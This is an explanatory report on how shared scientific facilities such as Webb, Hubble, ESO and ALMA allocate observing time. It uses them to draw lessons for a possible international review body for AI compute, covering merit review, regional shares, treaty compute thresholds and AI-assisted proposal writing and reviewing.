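# How shared scientific facilities allocate time, and what that offers a review body for AI compute

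## Why shared facilities ration time, and what an AI compute review would have to decide

A shared scientific facility is a large instrument or laboratory that several countries pay for and that scientists from many institutions use. Telescopes, particle accelerators, neutron and X-ray sources, fusion experiments and supercomputers can all be shared this way. Scientists usually ask for more time than the facility has, so it needs rules about who can use it and for how long. Some people who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) are now interested in these rules because they want to put the most advanced AI chips under international supervision, and somebody would then have to decide what may run on the chips.

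### Why countries build together, and why time runs short

Countries share facilities mainly because of the cost. An expert group from 15 countries and three international bodies oversaw the OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), a study of the biggest projects. The group found that new facilities routinely cost billions of euros to build and then need operating money for decades, while many funders report that they have reached the limit of what they can support. A country that cannot afford its own machine can share one with other countries. It can host the facility, join as a major or minor partner, or sign an agreement for access alone. It can also contribute in kind, by supplying components or services instead of money. The group advises partners to state at the outset what they expect back, including any fair return (*juste retour*), a rule that a member should get back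 roughly its share of the funding in time or contracts.

Joint funding makes the machine possible, but it also brings in more people who want to use it. The European Commission's voluntary *European Charter for Access to Research Infrastructures* (2024) distinguishes a facility's published data, which any number of people can use at once, from machine time, which is limited, so "a selection is required". Outside scientists get 65 to 80 percent of the time at European facilities, according to an overview by CERIC-ERIC (2022), a consortium of Central European laboratories, and in-house research and maintenance take the rest.

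Facilities usually measure the pressure on their time by oversubscription, the time requested divided by the time available. At an oversubscription of four, a facility turns away three hours of requests for every hour it grants. Each facility chooses its own unit, such as nights on a telescope or days on a beam. Supercomputer centres typically use processor hours, and the computing time available to users is called access time.

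### The parts of an allocation system

Requests for time generally pass through similar stages at most facilities, starting with eligibility, meaning who may apply. At the Commission's own laboratories, staff check this before any evaluator scores the proposal, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Submission and evaluation of proposals* (2022). Some facilities sell time to companies under private contracts that may stay confidential, which the Commission calls market-driven access, and the Commission has since adopted a separate voluntary charter for industrial users, as Engineers Ireland's *EU boosts access for firms to cutting edge research and tech infrastructures* reports. Industrial users are a side business for most scientific facilities, but they would probably be the main applicants for AI compute.

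Next, staff check whether the machine can do what the applicant wants. The *Access Policy* (2025) of E-RIHS, a European network of laboratories that study art and heritage objects, sets out the usual sequence of eligibility criteria, a feasibility check, and then review by outside experts.

Most systems rely mainly on merit review, also called peer review, in which experts in the field rank proposals by scientific quality. The panel that does the ranking is commonly called a time allocation committee. Some facilities use dual-anonymous review, in which neither proposers nor reviewers know each other's names. Others use distributed peer review, in which each team that submits a proposal must also rank a set of rival proposals. Merit review is a professional norm in Europe. ERF-AISBL's *Criteria for admission as a member*, the entry conditions of an association of European facilities, require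 access to follow the recommendations of independent peer-review committees wherever capacity is limited. ELI ERIC's *User Access Policy* (2021) grants free time on a group of high-power lasers on the same basis.

The norm is loosely defined. CERIC-ERIC complained in *Applicability and challenges related to the Charter for Open Access* (2021) that the Commission's earlier guidelines did not define "scientific excellence" or "peer review", and the list of definitions in the 2024 revision still omits both. Managers also add their own criteria. CERIC-ERIC mentions extra credit for young scientists and new users, which serves reasonable aims but is a policy choice rather than a finding about scientific quality.

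Many facilities then divide time by country. A contribution share is the time a member gets in proportion to what it pays. A host share is time for the country where the facility stands, regardless of what that country pays. The Commission accepts quotas based on grounds such as financial contributions and membership, as long as the facility tells users about them.

Facilities usually keep a small part of their time outside the competition. The director may grant this reserve, called director's discretionary time, without a normal round of review, for example when a star explodes between two deadlines. The Covid-19 pandemic required this kind of flexibility on a larger scale. *Optimising the Operation and Use of National Research Infrastructures* (Ewart, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) records that many facilities opened fast-track routes for work on the virus, and the OECD notes that some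 physics facilities turned their high-performance computers over to epidemiological modelling. *Access to Research Infrastructures and Charter on Access to RIs* (2023), a report by ESFRI, the European forum that plans research facilities, drew on a survey of 76 facilities and networks and recommended that the European Commission recognise "priority-driven" and "crisis" access as separate modes. The Commission adopted priority-driven access and included crises within it. Facilities may now select proposals for their relevance to a priority set beforehand, which gives much of the power in that mode to whoever sets the priority. Strategic access goes further, because a government or governing board declares a use important and grants it time outside ordinary merit review.

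In the last stage, a director or governing board commonly gives final approval, acting on the committee's advice. Rejected applicants can expect an explanation, since the European Commission asks facilities to give reasons for every decision. Appeals are less well supported. The Commission lists twelve steps that an access process may include, from application to dismantling the experiment, and appeal is not among them. Scientists mostly tolerate this because another call for proposals will open in a few months.

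### What it would mean to pool AI compute

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic used in machine learning. Developers connect thousands of them to make a large model. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is the use of a trained model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. A workload is any computing job, including training and inference. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

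The fullest account of how governments might gather such chips is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a draft treaty. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that favours a long halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would require each country to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a facility that it declares to an international technical body and opens to monitoring. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, would be illegal unless the technical body granted an exception for a use such as medicine. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American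 and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need none. The cluster limit follows from these thresholds. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed would reach the lower threshold in about a week but take two years to reach the upper one, so a small unmonitored cluster would be of little use for breaking the rules.

The treaty text treats training and inference differently because its purpose is to stop the development of more capable models while letting people keep using existing ones. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, which gives inspectors something to measure or restrict. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing model is doing nothing dangerous. They based this on the models of August 2025, and they accept that controls would have to cover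 inference too once AI can do a substantial part of AI research. A review body would then have to examine much more than a list of planned training runs.

Other proposals need less pooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals on the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Four require an authority to approve training in advance, but only the one by Scher and colleagues moves chips into monitored facilities. Workloads would therefore need approval under several plans, not just that one. The number of chips would make any of these plans daunting. The paper cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them.

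No review body for AI compute exists. International proposals remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and they rely on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters on the chip and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Shared public compute does exist, but for a different purpose. The European Union's joint supercomputing programme, which *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats as a working example, now offers European users machines for AI training to widen access.

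### Ranking, shares and the safety gate

Whoever reviews AI workloads might have to make three decisions that are easy to confuse: which good proposals get scarce time (ranking), how much time each country gets (shares), and whether a workload may run at all (a safety gate). The safety gate is a pass-or-fail check, separate from the ranking.

A made-up telescope shows how the first two interact. Suppose it has 100 nights to give and astronomers ask for 400. The committee ranks all the proposals, and the best 100 nights include 60 from country A and 40 from country B. If merit alone decided, those proposals would get the time. But if A pays only 30 percent of the budget and contribution shares are strict, its astronomers get 30 nights, and weaker proposals from B replace the other 30 nights of A's proposals. The members gain predictability but lose some good science, and how much they lose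 depends on how closely each country's share of the best proposals matches its share of the budget.

Unlike rationing, a safety gate applies even when there is time to spare. An observatory with empty nights has little reason to refuse a mediocre proposal, but a body that enforces a cap on AI training must refuse a forbidden run even if every chip is idle. Mistakes also have different consequences. If a telescope committee wrongly rejects a proposal, the team can try again, and if it wrongly accepts one, the observatory loses a few nights. Those who want a gate for AI fear that one wrong approval could do irreversible harm. A ranking only has to be accurate on average, but if they are right, that would not be good enough for a gate.

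Scientific facilities have decades of experience with ranking and shares, but less with gates, which they mostly use for dangers other than those of AI. Under the European Commission's guidelines, users must follow safety rules and give notice of any material or instrument that could bring risks into the facility. These rules protect people in and around the building, but do not cover whether an experiment's result could hurt people elsewhere, which is the main worry about a training run. The guidelines allow limits on access for reasons of national security and defence, but contain no procedure for deciding when such a limit applies. The technical check is the closest to a gate in form, since a proposal passes or fails it, but staff use it to judge whether the experiment can work.

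Who owns the chips determines which of the three decisions an AI body would face. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, large data centres may stay in private hands, so the market would still decide who gets computing time and inspectors would decide only whether a project may go ahead. At a jointly owned facility, the body would have to make all three decisions. But inspectors could also influence who gets computing time. Under the draft treaty, either the American or the Chinese inspector may withhold approval, and the article on training does not confine them to a fixed list of grounds. A government that wanted to hold back a rival's industry could therefore have its inspector withhold approval and cite safety as the reason.

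### Why people reach for CERN and ITER

Proposals to pool AI development often borrow the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, one advocate, described a "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (December 2024) as a single civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies and work in the open. He sees CERN as proof that countries can concentrate an expensive capability in one institution and still spread power over it widely. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has also called for a CERN for AI. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), would leave ultimate control with the member countries. The idea was still in dispute in June 2026, when Kettmaier's *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* argued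 that the real issue is who owns what, who governs it and which communities get the return.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, comes up for its membership, which includes the United States, China and Russia and so looks like evidence that rivals can build something together. Brundage lists it as a possible analogy, along with the International Space Station and the satellite organisation Intelsat.

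One weakness of these comparisons is that the plans would build AI, whereas a cap or a pause restricts it. An institution that is good at building AI may be bad at restricting it. Another is that CERN's work is civilian, while AI also has military uses. Brundage calls military AI one of the hardest parts of his plan and is unsure whether to exclude it. Governments are usually willing to let physicists choose the next experiment, but they may be much less willing to accept a foreign expert's opinion on a model that their armed forces or largest companies want.

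We therefore need to know whether governments at the existing facilities accept expert judgements that go against them, even when they have a strategic interest in the outcome. The evidence comes from the rules on who makes the final decision, and from what happened when members fell out.

The cases are ordered roughly by how much governments have at stake, from least to most. Space telescopes and large observatories come first, because few ministers care what astronomers observe. At the ALMA telescope in Chile, at neutron and X-ray sources and in the European Space Agency, a country's funding secures it a more definite amount of time or work. CERN's member governments leave the experiments to scientists but decide which countries may take part. ITER's members want the know-how for a future energy industry. Europe's public supercomputers come last, because the law governing them provides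 for security and defence use.

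## The Webb, Hubble and ESO telescopes: selection by merit, and how reliable it is

Astronomers allocate time on the largest telescopes almost entirely by merit review, and they have measured how well that review works. The James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA built with the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Canadian Space Agency (CSA), is among the hardest to get time on. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs the competition for Webb and for the older Hubble Space Telescope. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), an intergovernmental organisation with telescopes in Chile, runs a similar competition, and its staff have published frank studies of its reviewers.

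### One round of Webb proposals, from call to schedule

STScI awards Webb time in yearly rounds called cycles. It opened the call for Cycle 5 on 1 August 2025 and closed it on 15 October. Astronomers submitted 2,930 proposals (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*). STScI disqualified 75 of them, mostly for altering the template, exceeding the page limit or revealing the applicants' identities.

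Webb uses dual-anonymous review, so applicants must keep identifying details out of the text that reviewers read, as well as leaving their names off the cover page. They may not identify earlier work as their own, describe the team's expertise or mention that the project is a student's thesis. The team's credentials go in a separate part of the file, which the reviewers do not receive.

The other 2,855 proposals went to a Telescope Allocation Committee of about 550 astronomers. Requests for up to 20 hours went to external panels, whose members grade proposals separately and never meet. Most requests for between 20 and 130 hours went to 18 discussion panels, and longer ones went to one of two executive committees. Members of the discussion panels and executive committees first grade alone, then meet to discuss and regrade the top 30 to 35 percent, so most proposals fail on the first set of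 grades without discussion.

Each panel has a budget of hours in proportion to what its applicants requested, and it ranks proposals until they add up to twice that budget. Because demand sets each panel's share, STScI does not have to decide whether planets matter more than galaxies, but a field can increase its share by requesting more time.

The STScI director makes the final decision, on the committee's advice. The director considered the recommendations on 5 March 2026, and STScI (2026) announced the outcome on 13 March. The committee recommended 254 proposals and the director approved 254, or 8.9 percent of those reviewed. This was slightly above the forecast. *Researchers Submit Record Number of Ambitious Proposals for Webb's Fifth Year* (STScI, 2025) had predicted 8 percent. Competition was tighter when measured in hours, as applicants asked for 99,782 and won 8,009, a ratio of about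 12.5 to 1.

STScI then does the technical check, which at E-RIHS comes before expert review. Doing it last saves staff from checking the nine in ten proposals that are rejected. The check may lead to changes in how an observation runs, and staff also look for overlap with observations from earlier cycles. Cycle 5 observations began on 1 July 2026, but about a fifth of the year's time goes to work left over from previous cycles.

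### Minimum shares for Europe and Canada

ESA contributed to Webb largely in kind, including the launch and one of the instruments. In return, astronomers in its member states are guaranteed at least 15 percent of the observing time, as they are on Hubble. Canada's minimum on Webb is 5 percent. Such a minimum interferes less with merit review than a strict contribution share does, because it has no effect as long as the ranking gives the partner at least that much time.

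The ranking has given Europe more than its minimum share of Webb time. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) shows that teams led from ESA countries won 26.5 percent of the hours because they asked for so many, about a third of all the hours requested. They won roughly 6 percent of what they asked for, compared with 8 percent for all applicants. Canada's margin was much thinner. Canadian-led teams won 445 hours, or 5.6 percent, and losing one medium-sized proposal would have taken them below 5 percent for the year.

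Europe's guaranteed minimum share of Hubble time also looks safe. Hubble's time is allocated in orbits of the Earth, and Hamanowicz (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, reports that astronomers requested about 7.5 times as many orbits as were available. European-led teams accounted for 27 percent of the orbits requested. They would fall below the guarantee only if their success rate dropped to little more than half the average.

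Other observatories limit foreigners' access instead of guaranteeing them a minimum. The US National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) now gives teams led from outside the country at most 30 percent of the time on its main array, and those led from any one foreign country at most 10 percent, according to its *Constraints on Opportunities*. ESO ties access to membership. Australia has had a temporary partnership that lets its astronomers compete on equal terms with those of member states, but Ryder (2026), in *ESO Period 118 Call for Proposals*, told them that the call closing in September 2026 would be the last on that basis. After that, even an excellent Australian proposal will have only limited routes to the same telescopes.

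China has no guaranteed share of Webb, but teams led from China won time for 9 of their 56 proposals in Cycle 5, nearly twice the average rate. Since 2011, US law has restricted NASA's bilateral activity with China. In August 2026 STScI explained how the restriction applies to Webb, in a notice reproduced by Cowing (2026), in *JWST Cycle 6 Call for Proposals Policy Update [China]*. The committee will still review proposals from teams based only in China, or only in China and the United States. Those teams can still win time but cannot receive funding. STScI gives grants only to US investigators in any case, so the funding ban mainly affects Americans in joint teams. The political restriction limited funding without changing the experts' ranking, though the US government had little to lose by letting Chinese astronomers observe galaxies.

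### How often two panels agree

In *Peer Review under Review* (2018), Ferdinando Patat of ESO estimated how many of the same winners a second committee of equally qualified astronomers would choose from the same proposals. He analysed about 15,000 proposals that more than 500 referees had graded over eight years. Since several referees had graded each proposal, he could compare their grades directly and model what would happen if whole panels repeated the work.

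Individual referees agreed only slightly more often than chance. When one referee placed a proposal in the top quarter, another did so about a third of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if grading were random. Panels did better because averaging removes some of the noise. Two panels of six referees would agree on about 55 percent of the top quarter and about the same proportion of the bottom quarter, but on only about 33 percent in the middle of the ranking. Panels can therefore tell strong proposals from weak ones fairly well, but they are poor at ordering the ones in between.

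These figures describe grades that referees gave before they met. Discussion might improve the grades, or it might only lead the members of one panel to agree with each other, without making a second panel any more likely to share their view.

Webb selects far fewer than the top quarter of proposals. For a rough estimate of how this affects agreement, suppose that panel scores follow a bell curve and that two Webb panels agree as well as two ESO panels do. If each panel picked its best tenth, about 40 percent of their choices would be the same. That is four times what chance would give, but most of the winners would still change. A proposal that one panel placed right at the cut-off, whether it just won or just lost, would have about a one-in-four chance with the other panel. Even a proposal in the first panel's top 1 percent would succeed with the second only about six times in ten.

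An observatory can tolerate this disagreement among reviewers. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz acknowledge that many excellent proposals that reviewers liked did not get time, so a different panel would probably have filled the schedule with equally good science. The disagreement does hurt the astronomers who miss out, some of whom need the data for a thesis or a job. A safety gate would be much harder to defend if its reviewers disagreed as often.

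ESO has also tested whether applicants can do the reviewing. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020), by Wolfgang Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 172 volunteers who had applied for ESO time each graded eight rival proposals. The ordinary panels also reviewed these proposals, and they alone decided who got time. The volunteers' rankings agreed with the panels' about as well as two panels would agree with each other. Software was also fairly good at predicting, from the volunteers' publications, which proposals they knew enough to judge.

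The volunteers' grades had no consequences, so the experiment could not show whether applicants would mark rivals down when they had something to gain. ESO has since made distributed review a regular part of its system, as has ALMA. Under distributed review, each lead applicant grades ten other proposals. In the round that closed in September 2025, the expert panels read 30 percent of proposals, which accounted for 76 percent of the time requested. Distributed review handled the many small requests. ESO sets the dividing line after the deadline, so applicants cannot choose their reviewers by adjusting the size of a request.

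### What hiding the names changed

Two panels can agree and both be wrong, for instance if both favour famous names. The best-known evidence of such a bias comes from Hubble. In *Gender-Correlated Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (2014), Neill Reid of STScI compared success rates by the lead investigator's gender across Cycles 11 to 21. Men did better than women in every cycle. The gap in any single cycle was small enough to be chance, but chance would rarely produce a gap in the same direction so many times in a row.

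STScI introduced dual-anonymous review for Hubble in 2018. In the first round, 8.7 percent of proposals led by women succeeded, against 8.0 percent of those led by men. Supporters of anonymous review often quote this result, but only 40 proposals won time, and one different decision would have put men ahead again. Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk compared the round with earlier cycles in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (2020), and their description of the results as "promising" seems about right. The long run of earlier results is better evidence that a bias existed than this one round is evidence that anonymity removed it.

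Webb has used anonymous review from the start, so we can't compare its results with and without anonymity. In Cycle 5, 46 percent of the successful lead investigators had never led a Webb programme before. We would expect this if reviewers ignore reputation, but also if the community of users is growing.

Anonymity does not prevent every possible bias. Committee members may apply for time themselves. In Cycle 5, they submitted 215 proposals to panels other than their own, and 18 succeeded, which is close to the average rate. Of the 28 that went to the member's own panel, 7 succeeded. A result that high would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. STScI takes conflicts of interest into account when it assigns proposals, so members should not be grading their own work. The numbers are small, and any set of tables this long will contain an oddity or two, but it would be worth checking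 whether the pattern recurs in later cycles.

### Is AI driving up demand?

Requests for Webb time are growing quickly. STScI's *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2024) reported 2,377 proposals for Cycle 4, requesting about nine times the hours available. By autumn 2026, STScI had received 3,639 proposals for Cycle 6, according to its observer news page *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. They requested 138,460 hours, about 18 times the 7,700 on offer.

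A similar apparent surge at ESO comes mostly from a change in the calendar. ESO received 1,285 proposals for Period 117, about 40 percent more than usual, and the time requested roughly doubled (ESO 2025). But Period 117 lasts twelve months, while earlier periods normally lasted six. ESO's *Call for Proposals for Period 116* (2025) describes that period as the last under the half-yearly system. Period 116 ran for seven months and drew 913 proposals, as ESO (2025) reported at the time. That is 130 proposals per month of observing, against 107 in Period 117.

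The rules also changed. ESO's *Call for Proposals for Period 117* (2025) let ordinary programmes request up to 200 hours, and ESO again accepted large programmes, which it had left out of Period 116. ESO's *Paranal Observatory Statistics* warns readers to allow for the longer period. ESO has since opened a fast-track call between the yearly ones, for which it reserved up to 15 percent of the time on its Very Large Telescope, according to its *La Silla Paranal Period 117 Time Allocation*. Applicants to the first such call asked for 4.3 times the hours available, which ESO (2026) calls comparable to Period 117. ESO's telescopes are heavily oversubscribed, but these figures do not show a sudden jump in demand.

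Demand for Webb has grown, and many people suspect AI is a cause. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports a similar rise at research funders. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute analysed 12 funders and found that applications rose by an average of 57 percent between 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 2025. They say they cannot yet establish how far AI is responsible.

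At least in Cycle 5, the increase in Webb proposals seems to have come mainly from more scientists leading them. The number of proposals rose by about 23 percent and the number of lead scientists by almost 17 percent, so proposals per lead scientist grew by only about 5 percent. AI might have encouraged some of the extra people to apply, but if easier writing were the main cause, we would expect to see its effect at Hubble too. Hubble received only about 50 more proposals in 2026 than the year before, an increase of roughly 6 percent. Cycle 6 may be different, since the AI systems of 2026 can do much more of the work.

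### Proposals that AI helped to write

The best evidence on how many astronomers use AI comes from a survey by Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat (2025). They wrote to about 2,300 people who had led ESO proposals in the previous ten rounds, and 827 replied. About 23 percent used large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to draft proposals, including 33 percent of doctoral students and 18 percent of faculty. Most of these users wanted clearer prose, and only two people had a model write the whole proposal, including suggestions for the scientific idea. About one user in ten thought AI had improved their success rate. These answers are at least a year and a half old, so the figures are probably higher now.

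ESO staff had already tested whether this help works. Jerabkova, Boffin and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals*, had ChatGPT rewrite the title, abstract and scientific case of five real proposals to make them more appealing to astronomers. They entered both versions in distributed review, and human reviewers marked the rewritten ones 0.18 points worse on a five-point scale. The difference was statistically significant, but the sample was very small and experienced ESO users had written all five proposals. Jerabkova and colleagues thought a newcomer with weaker English might gain more. They used ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, both long superseded, and found that version 3.5 made up scientific references.

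Observatories have mostly allowed applicants to use AI in writing proposals. ESO holds the lead applicant responsible for the text, however it was produced. STScI's *HST New and Important Features* requires Hubble applicants to declare AI-generated material or be disqualified. Enforcement looks light so far. In Webb's Cycle 5, STScI issued five warnings over generative AI and disqualified nobody. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz noted, only as an anecdote, that the people who submitted the most proposals in that cycle won nothing.

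AI causes reviewers more trouble when it writes well than when it writes badly. Rees and Wilsdon report that the share of grant applications below the quality threshold fell from 20 percent in 2018 to 5 percent in 2025. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees describes a "quality compression" in which weak applications improve and the best do not. If this happens to telescope proposals, more of them will fall near the cut-off, where panels already agree least.

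Rees and Wilsdon want funders to rely less on the written proposal and more on the applicant's and team's track record, which an AI system cannot fake so easily. This would undo Hubble's 2018 move to anonymous review, because reviewers cannot weigh a track record without knowing whose it is. An observatory that adopted the idea would have to choose between guarding against reputation bias and guarding against polished text. It could perhaps keep the ranking anonymous and check the leading teams' records afterwards, though this would help only if many of the weaker teams had poor records.

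### AI as a reviewer

In the ESO survey, 28 people, or about 3 percent, said they used AI when reviewing. Some used it only to learn about an unfamiliar subject or to tidy their comments. ESO has since tightened its rules, and its *Call for Proposals for Period 118* (2026) says any use of AI to evaluate proposals is "strictly forbidden". The stated reason is confidentiality, since a reviewer who pastes a proposal into a public chatbot has given it to an outside company. This concern would not rule out a model running on ESO's own computers. The ban is hard to enforce, and Rees argues that software for detecting AI text raises too many false alarms to be useful.

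Jerabkova and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade the same five proposals in their original and rewritten versions. Its grades were better than the human reviewers' by 0.58 points on the originals and by almost a full point on the rewritten versions. Two versions of ChatGPT gave one proposal grades of 2.3 and 1.2, a difference large enough to move it from the second tier of the schedule to the first. The paper's abstract says that ChatGPT tended to prefer its own writing, but the average preference was only 0.11 points and was not statistically significant. Most of the gap between ChatGPT and the human reviewers on the rewritten versions was already present on the originals. Jerabkova and colleagues attribute the rest to ChatGPT grading the rewritten versions better than the originals and the human reviewers grading them worse.

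Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, built a system of several AI agents that imitates a whole review panel. They tested it on the abstracts of 13,411 successful Hubble proposals. Observatories do not publish rejected proposals, so the researchers made substitutes by deleting sentences from the successful abstracts, shuffling the rest and replacing exact figures with vague words. The system accepted 87 percent of the real abstracts but rejected only 47 percent of the damaged ones. A single AI reviewer did better overall, accepting 80 percent of the real abstracts and rejecting 58 percent of the damaged ones. The extra stages mainly made the system more lenient, which is a serious fault when nine in ten proposals must be rejected.

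Wang and colleagues also had one agent revise abstracts in response to another agent's comments. After a single revision the acceptance rate rose from 33 to 99 percent, while the average score fell by about a point. No human astronomer judged whether the revised abstracts were better. Rees worries about this kind of loop, in which AI both writes and reviews, and the process ends up measuring how well a text imitates past winners.

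Both tests used models that are now well behind the best ones, so their results don't show how a current model would perform. The test design is a more lasting problem, because showing that an AI reviewer is good enough would require the full text of proposals that real committees rejected, which the observatories keep confidential. Even with those proposals, human panels would be an imperfect standard, because a perfect reviewer would still disagree with any one panel much of the time.

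### Sharing out the reviewing

Observatories have responded to the pressure mainly by changing who reviews. For Cycle 6, STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* moves most requests for 20 to 50 hours from the discussion panels to the external panels, so reviewers will no longer discuss them. It also warns lead applicants that they may have to review in Cycle 7 or find a willing team member to do it. For Period 118, ESO made explicit that anyone who submits a proposal agrees to serve as a reviewer, or to send a delegate, if the proposal goes to distributed review.

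Direct limits on applications are rarer. ESO bars teams that failed in its first fast-track call from resubmitting the same proposal to the second. STScI prohibits near-identical proposals within a cycle, but its list of changes for Cycle 6 includes no cap on the number per person. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, adopted a cap in 2025 after some investigators submitted large numbers of applications. UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications at 6 per Year* gives the limit as six a year for each lead researcher. A cap like this would probably have done little to slow the growth in Webb proposals in Cycle 5, which came mostly from more people applying.

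## The ALMA telescope: merit ranking inside fixed regional shares

The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA) is a radio telescope in northern Chile that combines signals from many dishes to observe cold gas and dust, for example in the disks where planets form. ALMA's regional shares are a maximum as well as a minimum, and they affect who gets time in every round. On Webb, by contrast, teams led from Europe and Canada won more than their guaranteed minimums in Cycle 5.

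*Users' Policies* (ALMA, 2026) lists three organisations that lead the partnership: ESO for its member states, the National Science Foundation (NSF) for the United States, and the National Institutes of Natural Sciences (NINS) for Japan. Agencies from Canada, Taiwan and South Korea also take part. To divide observing time, ALMA groups these countries into Europe, North America and East Asia, and treats Chile, the host, as a fourth region.

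Europe and North America each get 33.75 percent of ALMA's observing time, East Asia gets 22.5 percent and Chile gets 10 percent. Chile's share is set aside first, and the other three regions divide the remaining 90 percent in the ratio 3:3:2. ALMA offers 4,300 hours a year on its main array of 12-metre dishes, so each percentage point equals 43 hours. It enforces the shares only on that array, not on its two smaller ones.

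### How applicants rank each other

ALMA used panels of experts until 2019. The last of those rounds needed 158 reviewers, and a panel member typically had about 100 proposals to read. The observatory switched most proposals to distributed peer review in 2021 and extended it a year later to everything except the largest requests (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026, *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*).

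Each team that submits a proposal names one member as its reviewer, who receives ten rival proposals. *ALMA Proposal Review* (Corvillón 2026), a briefing for applicants, explains that a reviewer for several proposals gets ten for each, up to thirty in total. The reviewer ranks each set from 1 (strongest) to 10 (weakest) on scientific merit alone and writes comments for the applicants. The review is dual-anonymous. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the team's own proposal can be rejected. The reviewers never meet, but they have two weeks to read one another's anonymous comments and revise their rankings. Reviewers have changed only 6.5 percent of their rankings at this stage.

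According to ALMA's guide to the review, staff then merge the rankings by dropping each proposal's worst rank and averaging the rest. If nine reviewers rank a proposal second and one ranks it last, in tenth place, its average is 2.0 instead of 2.8, so a single hostile or careless reviewer does much less damage. Staff then put the averages from the five fields of astronomy on a common scale and combine them into one list.

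Reviewers could still try to improve their own team's chances by marking down rivals. Each sees only a small fraction of more than 1,800 proposals, so the gain would be tiny, and the regional shares probably make it smaller. A Chilean team competes mainly with other Chilean teams for Chile's hours, so its reviewer has little reason to mark down a European proposal. The temptation is greatest when two teams propose similar science on the same object, and then the reviewer must declare a conflict of interest.

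Requests for more than 50 hours on the main array go to a panel instead. In Cycle 12, the 2025 round, 18 experts and a chair considered 43 such large programmes with help from 79 outside assessors, and ALMA scheduled six, according to the Joint ALMA Observatory's *ALMA Cycle 12 Proposal Review* (2025).

### From the ranking to the observing queue

Staff first put the large programmes that the panel recommended into the queue, up to a limit. As they work down the rest of the ranking, they have to consider how many hours each region has left and match proposals to the expected weather, the part of the sky that is visible and the layout of the dishes, which ALMA changes during the year. As ALMA tells applicants, a proposal can therefore lose to a lower-ranked one for reasons unrelated to its region. When two teams ask for nearly the same observation, the team with the higher-ranked proposal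 normally gets it, but if the rankings are close, ALMA may take the regional shares into account.

Each accepted proposal gets a grade of A, B or C. Grade A takes up to a third of the available hours, and unfinished A projects stay in the queue for a second year. Grade B fills the rest. Grade C is a reserve for times when the weather or the telescope's efficiency differs from the forecast, and in Cycle 12 it contained almost as many hours as A and B together. Staff balance the regions separately within grades A and B. Otherwise, a region could be assigned its full share of hours but get most of them at low priority.

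### Charging each hour to a region

To enforce the shares, ALMA counts the time for every observation against one or more regions. An ordinary proposal counts against the region of the lead investigator's employer. Large programmes can have several leaders, and their time is divided among the leaders' regions. If a 100-hour programme has two leaders in Europe, one in Chile and one in the United States, 50 hours count against Europe's share and 25 each against Chile's and North America's. Astronomers in Taiwan can choose an affiliation that divides the time equally between East Asia and North America.

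Because only the leaders count, a team has a reason to choose one from a region with less competition. ALMA forbids the most obvious tricks. An astronomer with jobs in two regions must use the one where they spend most of their time, and a team may not submit the same proposal under leaders from different regions. Deliberately giving a false affiliation risks sanctions against the astronomer's projects. Under these general rules, a team with members in several regions can still choose its leader with the shares in mind. Chile sets extra conditions for using its share, and probably needs them most, since its hours are the easiest to win.

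ALMA tracks each region's share in hours of usable observations, rather than hours awarded, and tries to even out any imbalance over two-year periods. Hours that produce data with no scientific value don't count against any region's share, unless the team supplied the wrong coordinates, in which case they count against its region as though the observation had worked. The two-year period matters most for Chile, whose time in grades A and B went to only 21 projects in Cycle 12. A single large programme led entirely from Chile would use more than a tenth of the country's hours for the year.

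Astronomers from countries outside the partnership can also apply. ALMA deducts their time from all four regions in proportion to their shares, so a ten-hour project led by an outsider takes one hour from Chile. Once outsiders have used 5 percent of the total, or about 215 hours, any further time comes out of North America's share alone. In Cycle 12 outsiders won only 45 hours in grades A and B. They asked for twice as much time in Cycle 13, and would reach the limit if they won about one in seven of those hours.

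ALMA limits director's discretionary time to 5 percent of the total, according to KASI, the Korean partner institute. Astronomers can request it at any time of year, and successful requests get grade A. ALMA's charging policy covers "all proposals", so this time appears to count against the regional shares too.

### The 2026 round as a worked example

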